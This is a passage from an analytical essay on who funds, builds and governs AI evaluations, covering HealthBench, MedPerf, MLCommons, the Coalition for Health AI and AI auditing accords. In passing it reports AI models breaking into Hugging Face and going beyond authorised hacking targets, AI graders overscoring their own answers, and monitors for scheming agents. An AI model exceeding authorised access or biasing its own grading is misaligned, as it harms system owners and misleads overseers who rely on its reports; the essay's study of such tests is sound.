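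Reputation gives evaluators at universities and charities a reason to report what they find, but it doesn't oblige developers to respond. The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. A university can't create these procedures alone. A legal requirement doesn't always help either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

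### Careers and upkeep

Critics say that academic careers reward people for making new tests rather than maintaining old ones. A new benchmark brings a publication and citations, while correcting somebody else's answer key usually brings neither. Grants also often end before a test needs its first serious repairs. There is little hard evidence on how much this matters, but the pattern is plausible. In the last couple of years, Stanford's patient records alone have gone into three medical benchmarks: MedHELM, NOHARM and PhysicianBench. They test different things, so the work isn't wasted, but all three now need maintenance.

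MedHELM also shows that maintenance work can be published, in this case in *Nature Medicine*. Half of it consists of older benchmarks that the team converted to a common format so that others could keep using them. Bedi and colleagues also found reference answers in one radiology dataset that contained facts from the patient's record that the model had never seen. They removed the suspect items, recalculated the scores and found that the ranking didn't change. But the journal published this maintenance as part of something new, and it is unlikely to publish an annual update.

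A charity-funded institute can get around this problem by employing engineers whose careers don't depend on papers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR has hired some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations on a very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. A university could hire such engineers too, if a funder would pay for the posts.

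### Industry grants and a few large donors

Universities also take money from AI companies, and few could promise what METR promises about its funding. Defenders of academic testing can answer that a university has many sources of income and is unlikely to depend on any single grant for its survival. They can also point to open methods, which let anyone who suspects that Microsoft's involvement skewed MedHELM rerun the public benchmarks and compare the results. Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks, so for those they must rely on declarations of interest and the group's reputation.

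Charitable funding also carries the risk that a few donors decide what gets tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. In Epoch AI's published accounts, for example, about 96% of the roughly $50 million in grants with a stated amount came from one funder, Coefficient Giving.

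Donors who fear catastrophe will tend to fund tests for catastrophe. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that publicity also favors these tests, because a frightening new ability gets more attention than a dull reliability test. Dave and colleagues list media sentiment among the things that guide funders. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most. Leicht proposes turning evaluators into ordinary service firms and letting governments and civil society choose the tests. That would stop evaluators from campaigning for rules that create demand for their own work, but it would make them dependent on clients.

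Donors do influence which topics get studied, but it is much less clear that they influence the findings. A donor who worries about runaway AI may pay for a test of it and still get a reassuring answer. Universities and charities also have different blind spots, which helps. A donor focused on catastrophes would probably not have thought of testing whether a model can sort hospital referrals, and Stanford's doctors had little reason to study whether AI agents might escape their developers' control. Both are likely to miss everyday harms from general chatbots, which neither hospitals nor foundations regard as their business. METR's range of donors gives it some protection against capture by any one of them, but most of them gave to an organisation that already had a settled view of which risks matter.

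### Pay

AI companies pay far more than universities or charities, and they want the same people. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in a fundraising post that METR can't settle for cheaper staff because it has to judge companies' arguments that their models are safe. Those arguments increasingly depend on details of how the companies trained the models. The people best able to spot a flaw could often be working at the company that made the argument, so METR has to compete with the companies for them.

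So far, this problem has been serious but not fatal. METR reports that, with donors' support, it has hired researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Some researchers will accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Medical tests are less affected, because physicians can write questions or mark answers for a few hours a week without giving up their jobs, as the clinicians who checked MedHELM did. The problem is worst for tests of frontier models, where an institute needs full-time specialists and a single developer can hire away several of them at once.

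## The case for tests built by the companies themselves

The companies that outbid METR for researchers can also have them write tests. A developer has money and engineers, sees new abilities before anyone else, and knows what people ask its models. Esposito and Zhang's argument about underinvestment leaves out one reason a developer would pay for tests. It needs to know whether its next model is better than its last, so it would build many tests even if nobody else used them. Publishing a finished test costs little and benefits everyone else. This reasoning works best for abilities the company wants to improve, such as medical advice.

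AI companies can test their models on a scale that is hard for anyone else to match. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. OpenAI's network of over 260 physicians has reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, whereas the clinicians who checked MedHELM's graders rated 56. OpenAI also runs automated monitors on live conversations. By its own count, the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Universities could not have measured this because they don't have access to the conversations, which also means that outsiders can't check the result.

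Early access also lets a company write tests quickly. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, with production safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI also worried that its models had already seen the software flaws in an existing hacking benchmark, so it made a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39% on the new one. But OpenAI calls the new version internal, and a test that stays inside the company does little for anyone else. The case for company tests is much stronger when the company publishes them, as OpenAI did with HealthBench.

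### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it because it considered many existing tests unrealistic, not rigorously checked against medical opinion, or too easy to show further improvement in the best models. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Each conversation has about 11 criteria on average, covering accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and whether the answer follows instructions.

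Suppose a user writes that her father, who takes blood thinners, hit his head an hour ago and now has a headache. An invented set of criteria, and one model's results, might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to take him to an emergency department now | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the skull | +6 | Yes |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting and confusion | +5 | Yes |
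| Asks which blood thinner he takes | +4 | No |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the headache | −6 | Yes |

The answer earns 10 + 6 + 5 = 21 points and loses 6 for the ibuprofen, which can make bleeding worse. That leaves 15 of a possible 25, a score of 0.60. Without the ibuprofen it would have scored 0.84. An answer with enough errors can score below zero, but if a model's average over all the conversations is negative, OpenAI counts it as zero.

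The test separated models well when it was new. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the later o3 scored 59.8%. On a subset of 1,000 especially hard conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 scored 31.6%.

### The model that does the marking

Testing one model on all 5,000 conversations takes more than 55,000 judgments about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 to make these judgments and compared a sample of them with physicians' judgments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 out of 1 on macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying criteria an answer meets and criteria it misses. It agreed with physicians between 55% and 75% of the time, depending on the kind of criterion, which is about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

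The grader was therefore roughly as good as a doctor, but doctors are not very consistent at this task. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed more than 60,000 of the doctors' verdicts and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come mainly from a few unusually strict or lenient ones. Missing information in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore help, but probably not much, because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

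A grader can agree with doctors on average and still favour one company. For *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins had 12 models answer HealthBench and then grade all the answers, including their own. They compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five large models and adjusted for the grader's general leniency. GPT-5 still overscored its own answers by 4 to 5 points out of 100, and one small Google model did so by nearly 11. The bias was strongest on criteria that deduct points and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

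In the same results, GPT-5 didn't favour gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, and gpt-oss-120B didn't favour GPT-5. OpenAI models may therefore be able to grade each other without favouritism, though two models are too few to be confident of this. In a separate test of instruction-following, having models from several companies vote on each verdict reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

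### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, for models that help clinicians with their work. It has 525 cases covering consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership), physicians wrote the conversations and scored them at several levels, and OpenAI then filtered the data. Automated graders can give longer answers extra points, so the scoring described in *InclusionMed* (2026) adjusts for length.

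OpenAI chose the examples partly because its own models did poorly on them, which at first puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each fail 20 of 100 candidate questions, and 10 of those failures are shared. A test made only from the OpenAI model's failures would give that model 0 out of 20 and its rival 10 out of 20. It would exclude the 10 questions that only the rival failed. OpenAI also considered factors other than difficulty, so the real disadvantage is presumably much smaller, and it should shrink with later OpenAI models. But OpenAI's progress between models will then look faster than it would on a neutral sample, because the test concentrates on faults that the older models had and the newer ones may have fixed.

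OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra compares six models on the length-adjusted score:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI substituted the weaker Opus 5, which may help explain why Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor. Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points, which is less than GPT-5's bias toward its own answers in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues. GPT-5.4 was not grading its own answers here, so the bias may be smaller or absent, but choosing between the top three models on these figures would be unwise.

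### Who decides what a good answer is

Critics' most basic objection is that the company decides what counts as a good answer. Physicians write the criteria, but OpenAI recruits the physicians and selects the cases. If OpenAI had skewed the criteria to favor its models, some would probably conflict with ordinary medical guidance. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional with clinical guidelines. It set aside 150 that concerned matters such as formatting. Of the remaining 985, the guidelines supported 881 (89%) and contradicted 28. A language model did most of the matching, and the paper's more cautious estimate of support is 86%. Either figure makes deliberate skewing look unlikely.

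The criteria's omissions are a bigger problem. If the answer about the head injury had recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, it would have scored 0.84, because none of the five criteria mentions paracetamol.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often rubrics miss medical errors. They took answers written by o3, used another model to insert a single medical error into each, and scored both versions. Clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Most often the score did not change at all. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, HealthBench reached only 0.599 at distinguishing the original answers from the altered ones. HealthBench Professional, which averages about two criteria per case, was close to 0.5. Wrong doses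 were among the hardest errors to catch, although the reviewers agreed that they mattered.

This is a serious weakness in a medical test, but company ownership probably didn't cause it. Farrow and colleagues found similar blind spots in LiveMedBench, where a language model writes the criteria from online consultations. No list of criteria written in advance can anticipate every wrong number. Checking each claim against search results caught many of the planted errors, but it also flagged 55% of the original answers.

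The timing of releases is harder to defend. OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for American health workers. With the launch, it announced that GPT-5.4 had beaten doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The original HealthBench had produced a very similar headline a year earlier. Outsiders needed months to find the blind spots, and by then the product was on sale or in use. A company is also unlikely to launch a product alongside a test it fails.

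### What outsiders did with the data

OpenAI's best reply is that it published the data in which its critics found these faults. Anyone can download the conversations, criteria and physicians' verdicts. Hisada and colleagues built their Japanese test from this data. The UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* page documents a version in its open library that lets users adjust the grading model's settings. Few company tests get this much scrutiny, and a hospital's private test would get almost none.

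Open data also let Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) respond to a criticism of *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, their comparison of general chatbots with two products made for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A reviewer objected that OpenAI had developed the health benchmark and its grader as well as the top-scoring model, GPT-5. The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that decided by majority vote. They also collected 100 real questions from clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and asked 12 physicians to rate the answers without knowing which system had written them.

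The main finding held up in the physicians' ratings, where all three general models beat both specialised products, but OpenAI's model no longer came first. Google's model averaged 3.62 out of 4, OpenAI's 3.54 and Anthropic's 3.52. These differences are too small to matter, and the model versions had changed since the first submission. The reviewer still thought the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench a supplement. That seems right for close comparisons between companies, but 12 physicians cannot mark tens of thousands of answers for every new model.

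OpenAI has also sometimes published results in which rivals beat its own models, as when Claude Fable 5 narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside ranking is a partial check on whether OpenAI's tests favor its own models. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 58 points, followed by other Anthropic models. The index and HealthBench Professional cover different models and tasks, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's test favors its models, but a buyer should look at both.

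Openness also has drawbacks. Public questions can leak into any developer's training data, and a company that gives a testing tool away can later withdraw it. Other developers have to trust that OpenAI did not train on its own criteria, since it had them first.

### Twelve hospital systems and one vendor

The Diagnostic AI Consortium, which began in August 2026, divides the work between company and outsiders differently. Twelve American health systems, which together treat nearly 20 million patients a year, formed it with Aidoc, a New York company whose software flags urgent findings in medical scans. Aidoc (2026) announced it as a way to make diagnosis safer, better and faster. The members plan to develop shared methods for evaluating diagnostic AI and to see whether it stays safe across different hospitals, patients and imaging equipment, according to ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems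 join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026).

The hospitals have data that OpenAI's critics lack on real patients and what happened to them. They have the scans and the radiologists' readings, and they can decide whether to switch the software on. Sutter Health's *AI Support at Scale Sets One Health System Apart* describes one member's test. Before going live, Sutter compared Aidoc-supported results with radiologists' interpretations in more than 10,000 of its own cases and found that they closely agreed. This kind of test shows more about how the software performs at a particular hospital than any set of written conversations can.

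Aidoc controls the platform that all the consortium's members use. If it changes the software, their earlier results may no longer apply, and sharing one vendor's system makes it harder to compare Aidoc's product with a competitor's. Aidoc is also a partner in the consortium, whose members will jointly design new ways of working and then measure their effects. AuntMinnie's *Twelve health systems form Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc* lists safety, quality and speed to diagnosis among the consortium's measures. Speed is easy to improve and advertise, but missed diagnoses are much harder to count because someone has to recheck scans that the software did not flag.

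The members are not neutral either. Advocate Health was already expanding its use of Aidoc's platform after a pilot, and Mercy (2026) had run it since January 2025. Mercy, Aidoc and a third organisation, AVIA, then published a white paper on more than 50,000 findings, which Mercy presented as evidence of faster diagnosis and earlier treatment. A hospital has strong reasons to notice when software misses a brain bleed, but it also has reasons not to tell the public it bought the wrong product. Anyone can download the HealthBench questions and check OpenAI's claims. Patient records have to stay private, so here outsiders will depend on the hospitals being willing to publish bad results and free to do so without Aidoc's consent.

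## The case for consortia of companies, hospitals and researchers

The Diagnostic AI Consortium has twelve hospital systems but only one vendor. The case for consortia is stronger when rival developers join, because then no single company owns the test or can withdraw it. The members share the cost, and each has something the others lack. Hospitals hold patient records, developers have models and engineers, and universities have researchers who can design a fair comparison.

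By sharing the cost, consortium members can fund a test that none of them would pay for alone. In the earlier example, a producer had no reason to spend £1 million on questions that would bring it only £600,000. Two companies in that position could pay £500,000 each, and both would gain £100,000. Each would still prefer the other to pay for everything, so consortia usually charge a fee and offer members some influence in return.

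### MLCommons

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium best known for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers run AI software. It has more than 125 members and welcomes companies, academics, governments and individuals "on a non-discriminatory basis", according to MLCommons' *Our Members*. The fees and voting rights in MLCommons' *Get Involved* vary a good deal:

| Member | Joining fee | Yearly fee | Vote |
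|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| University academic | None | None | Yes |
| Government body or nonprofit with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Government body or nonprofit with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
| Organisation with fewer than 10 staff | None | None | None listed |

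The yearly fee for large companies was $75,000 in late 2024, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. That is trivial for a frontier developer but a lot for a hospital, and a large nonprofit hospital would pay as much as Google without getting a vote. But hospitals can contribute without becoming members, since the medical working group is open to everyone.

No single company in MLCommons can outvote the rest, and academics get a vote for free. However, all the paying members with a vote are companies, so this arrangement protects MLCommons much better from any one company than from the industry as a whole.

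### How MedPerf works

MedPerf is MLCommons' platform for federated evaluation, which means sending a model to each hospital's data and collecting only the scores. Hospitals have good reasons not to pool their records. In *MedPerf*, Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2021) list the risk of theft, heavy penalties under privacy law and the likely public reaction. Preparing the data is also expensive, and the developer may get most of the profit.

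*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Suppose a group of doctors wants to know how well various programs outline brain tumours on MRI scans.

1. The doctors form a benchmark committee, perhaps with regulators, researchers and patient groups. The committee defines the task, including which patients to include, how experts should mark the tumours and how to score the results.
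2. The committee prepares three pieces of software. One converts scans to a common format, one is a sample model, and one calculates scores. It packages each as a container, a bundle that runs in the same way on different computers. The platform's administrator then approves the benchmark.
3. Each participating hospital converts its own scans, has experts mark the tumours and registers the dataset. It can upload summary statistics about the scans, but not the scans themselves.
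4. Each developer packages its model in a container. If the model passes a compatibility check, the committee can add it to the benchmark.
5. The hospital downloads the models, approves them and runs them on its own computers. The scoring software compares each model's outlines with the experts' markings.
6. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. MedPerf combines the scores from all the hospitals and releases them under rules set by the committee.

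The central server never holds a scan or a model. Models have no network access while they run, so they can't send patient data back to their developers. The scores reveal very little about patients, far less than the updates hospitals exchange when they train a model together.

The original design protected developers less well, because their models had to run on other people's computers. Karargyris and colleagues left most of that protection to the developers and promised more protection in later versions. The hospital could also use its right to withhold scores to hide a bad result for a product it already uses. The committee would see that a site was missing but wouldn't know why.

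### What the organisers cannot check

Outsiders have the most trouble checking whether the hospital's "correct" answers are correct. The best evidence comes from the Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge, a competition that used MedPerf to run 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022.

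After the competition, 16 of the institutions were able to share some of their test scans with the organisers. One organiser reviewed the scans and expert markings for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 cases, or 10.4%. Some markings were empty or very inaccurate, some scans were duplicates, and in 43 cases the person marking the scan had apparently mistaken blood for tumour. Nobody could make the same check at the other 16 institutions.

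Removing the faulty cases made no significant difference to the results, but Zenk and colleagues found some of the same mistakes in the training data. The models may have learned to treat blood as tumour, and a test with the same mistake in its answer key would mark that as correct.

A partial remedy is to run a good model first and review the cases where it disagrees with the experts. When the organisers ranked cases by how closely the model and the experts agreed, the lowest fifth contained 54% of the cases with major errors. Each hospital could do this without sharing scans, though its own staff would have to decide whether the model or the expert was wrong.

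The competition also took a lot of work. Setting up the software took several weeks, with organisers diagnosing faults at distant hospitals by email and video call. Five institutions ran only some of the models because of hardware problems. Computing was a smaller problem, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours. The process seems to have become easier since. MLCommons has added a browser interface, which a more recent study used to test a tumour model on 1,568 scans at seven sites. The study's lead investigator reported no significant delays from technical support.

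The results justify this effort. The top-ranked model did well at most institutions but failed on some patients, and its average scores were noticeably lower at some sites. Scores varied much less among the leading models than among hospitals. A hospital choosing between good products may therefore learn more by trying one on its own scans than by studying a ranking.

### The Google Cloud version

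In August 2026 MLCommons and Google Cloud released a version of MedPerf that also protects the model. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that the test runs inside a sealed area of the hardware. Before patient data becomes available, the system proves cryptographically that the approved code is running on the right kind of machine. During the test, neither the participants nor Google can see the data or the model's code. In the brain tumour work, one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and only 63% at another.

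Developers who refused to send their models to hospitals may accept this arrangement. But the test now runs on Google's machines, and Google develops medical AI itself, so the consortium depends more on one large company than it did when every hospital used its own computers. Sealing the data also doesn't correct mistakes in the experts' markings and, if anything, gives outsiders fewer chances to notice them.

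The same technology can be used for frontier models. Later that month Google DeepMind announced a trial with MLCommons, the auditing institute AVERI, Singapore's AI safety institute and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on questions that Google could not see, while the evaluators could not see the model's inner workings. This is especially useful to a consortium of rivals, since members could test each other's models without sharing their questions or their models' inner workings.

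### AILuminate

AILuminate is MLCommons' safety test for general-purpose chatbots. It sends prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades how well the chatbot resists. AILuminate measures behaviour, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's mock company networks measure a dangerous skill, hacking, so a model could do well on AILuminate and still be very good at hacking.

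Anyone can join the working group that develops AILuminate, so a government institute or a critic of the industry can argue for harder questions without paying. MLCommons limits the groups behind its main speed tests to members and affiliates.

Governments and nonprofits, however, have no vote. MLCommons lists "voting rights" as a benefit of membership but does not specify whether they cover the content of a test. If they do, companies can vote on the questions AILuminate uses to grade their own chatbots, while a government safety institute can only try to persuade them. There is no evidence that companies have used their votes to make the test easier, but outsiders would find it hard to tell without a public record of votes.

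### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) tried to set up a national network of "assurance labs" to check that medical AI was safe, fair and effective. The project was much more ambitious than MedPerf, and it failed. CHAI is an American nonprofit whose founding partners included hospital systems, insurers and technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Its leaders proposed the network in late 2023 in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes in detail what followed.

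CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, promoted a plan for about 30 labs that would reflect the country's geography and population. He said at least 32 companies were interested in having their technology used to test AI tools. The Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the FDA was short of staff and money. Two senior health officials were nonvoting members of CHAI's board until July 2024. That September, the deputy health secretary said the government would launch a national network of labs, and Anderson told a reporter he had no idea what the announcement meant.

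In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to discuss basic questions, including who the labs' main customers were, who would pay for the tests, how poorer hospitals would get the findings, and how labs would disclose conflicts of interest. These were good questions, but it was rather late to ask them, since Anderson was already telling reporters that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

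The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson recalls a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to oversee many more. After similar conversations, CHAI decided to help hospitals manage AI they already had instead of testing products before purchase. It did not announce the change until June, when Anderson described it as a difference in "naming conventions".

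A list of partner companies replaced the labs. One, BeeKeeperAI, tests heart-failure software on data from two medical schools, which is close to what a lab would have done. Most of the others sell tools that help hospitals keep track of their AI. CHAI vetted these companies and called them "assurance resource providers", and at least one signed a certification agreement. In February 2026, that company told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked its partners to stop describing themselves as certified.

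Federal officials attacked CHAI in October 2025, months after it had dropped the assurance labs. In the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, compared CHAI's role to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. They accused the Biden administration of giving large companies the power to stifle start-ups, and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance labs. O'Neill told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel", but also stressed that it had no regulatory authority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. His statement about CHAI's authority is hard to reconcile with the claim that the previous administration had let it regulate.

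Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the attack. Anderson says that no hospitals or other healthcare providers left, and that several joined.

Anderson says the labs failed because CHAI expected doctors and nurses to want tests before purchase, when they cared more about monitoring afterwards. Critics argue that the whole project arose because large companies wanted to control which products reached the market. Republican members of Congress and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had been making this argument since 2024, though the firm has its own interest because it invests in start-ups.

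The critics' explanation doesn't account well for the collapse, because large companies that wanted to control the market would have had good reason to keep the labs. Anderson's explanation fits the facts better, although it presents a failure as a case of listening to members. It may also be incomplete, since hospitals may have wanted the tests without wanting to pay for them. A hospital that pays for monitoring learns about its own systems, but a test before purchase helps every hospital considering the product, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Charging vendors would have raised the money, but it would also have made the labs depend on the companies whose products they tested.

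A smaller version of the idea has survived at the American Heart Association, a charity that is developing an AI assessment lab with the company Dandelion Health to check software that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The lab covers one area of medicine and, unlike the national network, has an obvious owner. In Europe, TEF-Health has built a large network of hospitals and test sites, but with public money.

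### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers. Its members fund it through fees, according to its *Our mission*, and it doesn't lobby. Membership is much more restricted than at MLCommons. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

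In October 2023 the forum's founding members helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers to study frontier AI. The fund has received a little over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the contributors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

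The fund has made two rounds of grants. The first, in 2024, went to researchers it had approached about new ways to evaluate models. At the time, the fund paid only for work on models that developers had already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction made the work easier to arrange, but it excluded tests that might have delayed a release.

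The second round, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 groups chosen from over 100 proposals, an average of at least $450,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users or developers, and SecureBio, which is testing whether agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. The fund had asked for proposals about a year earlier, a long time in a field where tests go out of date quickly.

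The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first, so the companies did not handle the grants themselves. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund. The forum's board represents the developers, so an industry body now manages the money for outside tests of its members' models. There is no evidence that the forum has steered grants towards topics that suit the developers, but contributors and applicants now have to trust that it acts independently.

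The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems. Even the original sum is much less than the UK AI Security Institute spends in a year. Grants of this size can pay for useful new tests but are unlikely to keep them running for long.

### The cartel objection

Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* reports that O'Neill told Politico nobody should feel forced to submit work to competitors "or people that are entangled with their competitors". Companies that run a test together could keep start-ups out by adding requirements that only large companies can afford, or they could agree to keep the test easy. American health officials worried mainly about the first. In frontier AI the second is probably the bigger danger, because every developer involved benefits from an easy safety test.

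CHAI replied that it is open and voluntary. By its own count it had 3,000 member organisations, 700 of them start-ups, and each company got only one seat in a working group. But Gizmodo also notes that founding partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had guaranteed seats on an advisory board that reported to the directors. Start-ups could therefore join in large numbers and still have less influence than the founding partners over the organisation's direction. A voluntary test can also become compulsory in practice if hospitals won't buy a product without it.

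This objection applies less to MedPerf because it doesn't rely on a single official test. A group that dislikes one tumour benchmark can form its own committee and propose another on the same platform. MLCommons still has to approve the new benchmark, so it should publish its reasons for any refusal.

Cooperation between rivals can also work well. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An association that insures boilers loses money when its inspectors miss a fault, but MLCommons loses nothing directly if AILuminate passes a dangerous chatbot. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund, and suggest that an independent nonprofit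 run it, partly to ease competition-law concerns. They cite Meridian's role in the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but that role ended when Meridian closed.

Open membership mostly helps keep start-ups from being excluded, and only if newcomers have real power. Publishing votes would do more to stop companies from weakening a test, because everyone could see which developers had voted to drop a difficult category. Working groups probably settle many details without a vote, so drafts and written objections should be public too. MLCommons could also give votes to the governments and nonprofits that already pay the full fee.

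## The case for charging developers and letting a neutral body choose the evaluator

In a consortium, the developers who pay for a test usually have a say in it too. Supporters of a pooled fee want developers to keep paying but lose that say, with a neutral body choosing the evaluators. They are mainly responding to another arrangement now spreading in frontier AI, in which each developer hires its own outside auditor.

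### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

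In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Some auditors may therefore start work before there are any standards to check. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

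The accord doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent either. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that it sets no qualifications or rules on conflicts of interest. A developer could ask the firm that helped design its controls to assess them, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. The gap is real, though Desai's company sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements.

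Anthropic has already chosen its evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, but Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

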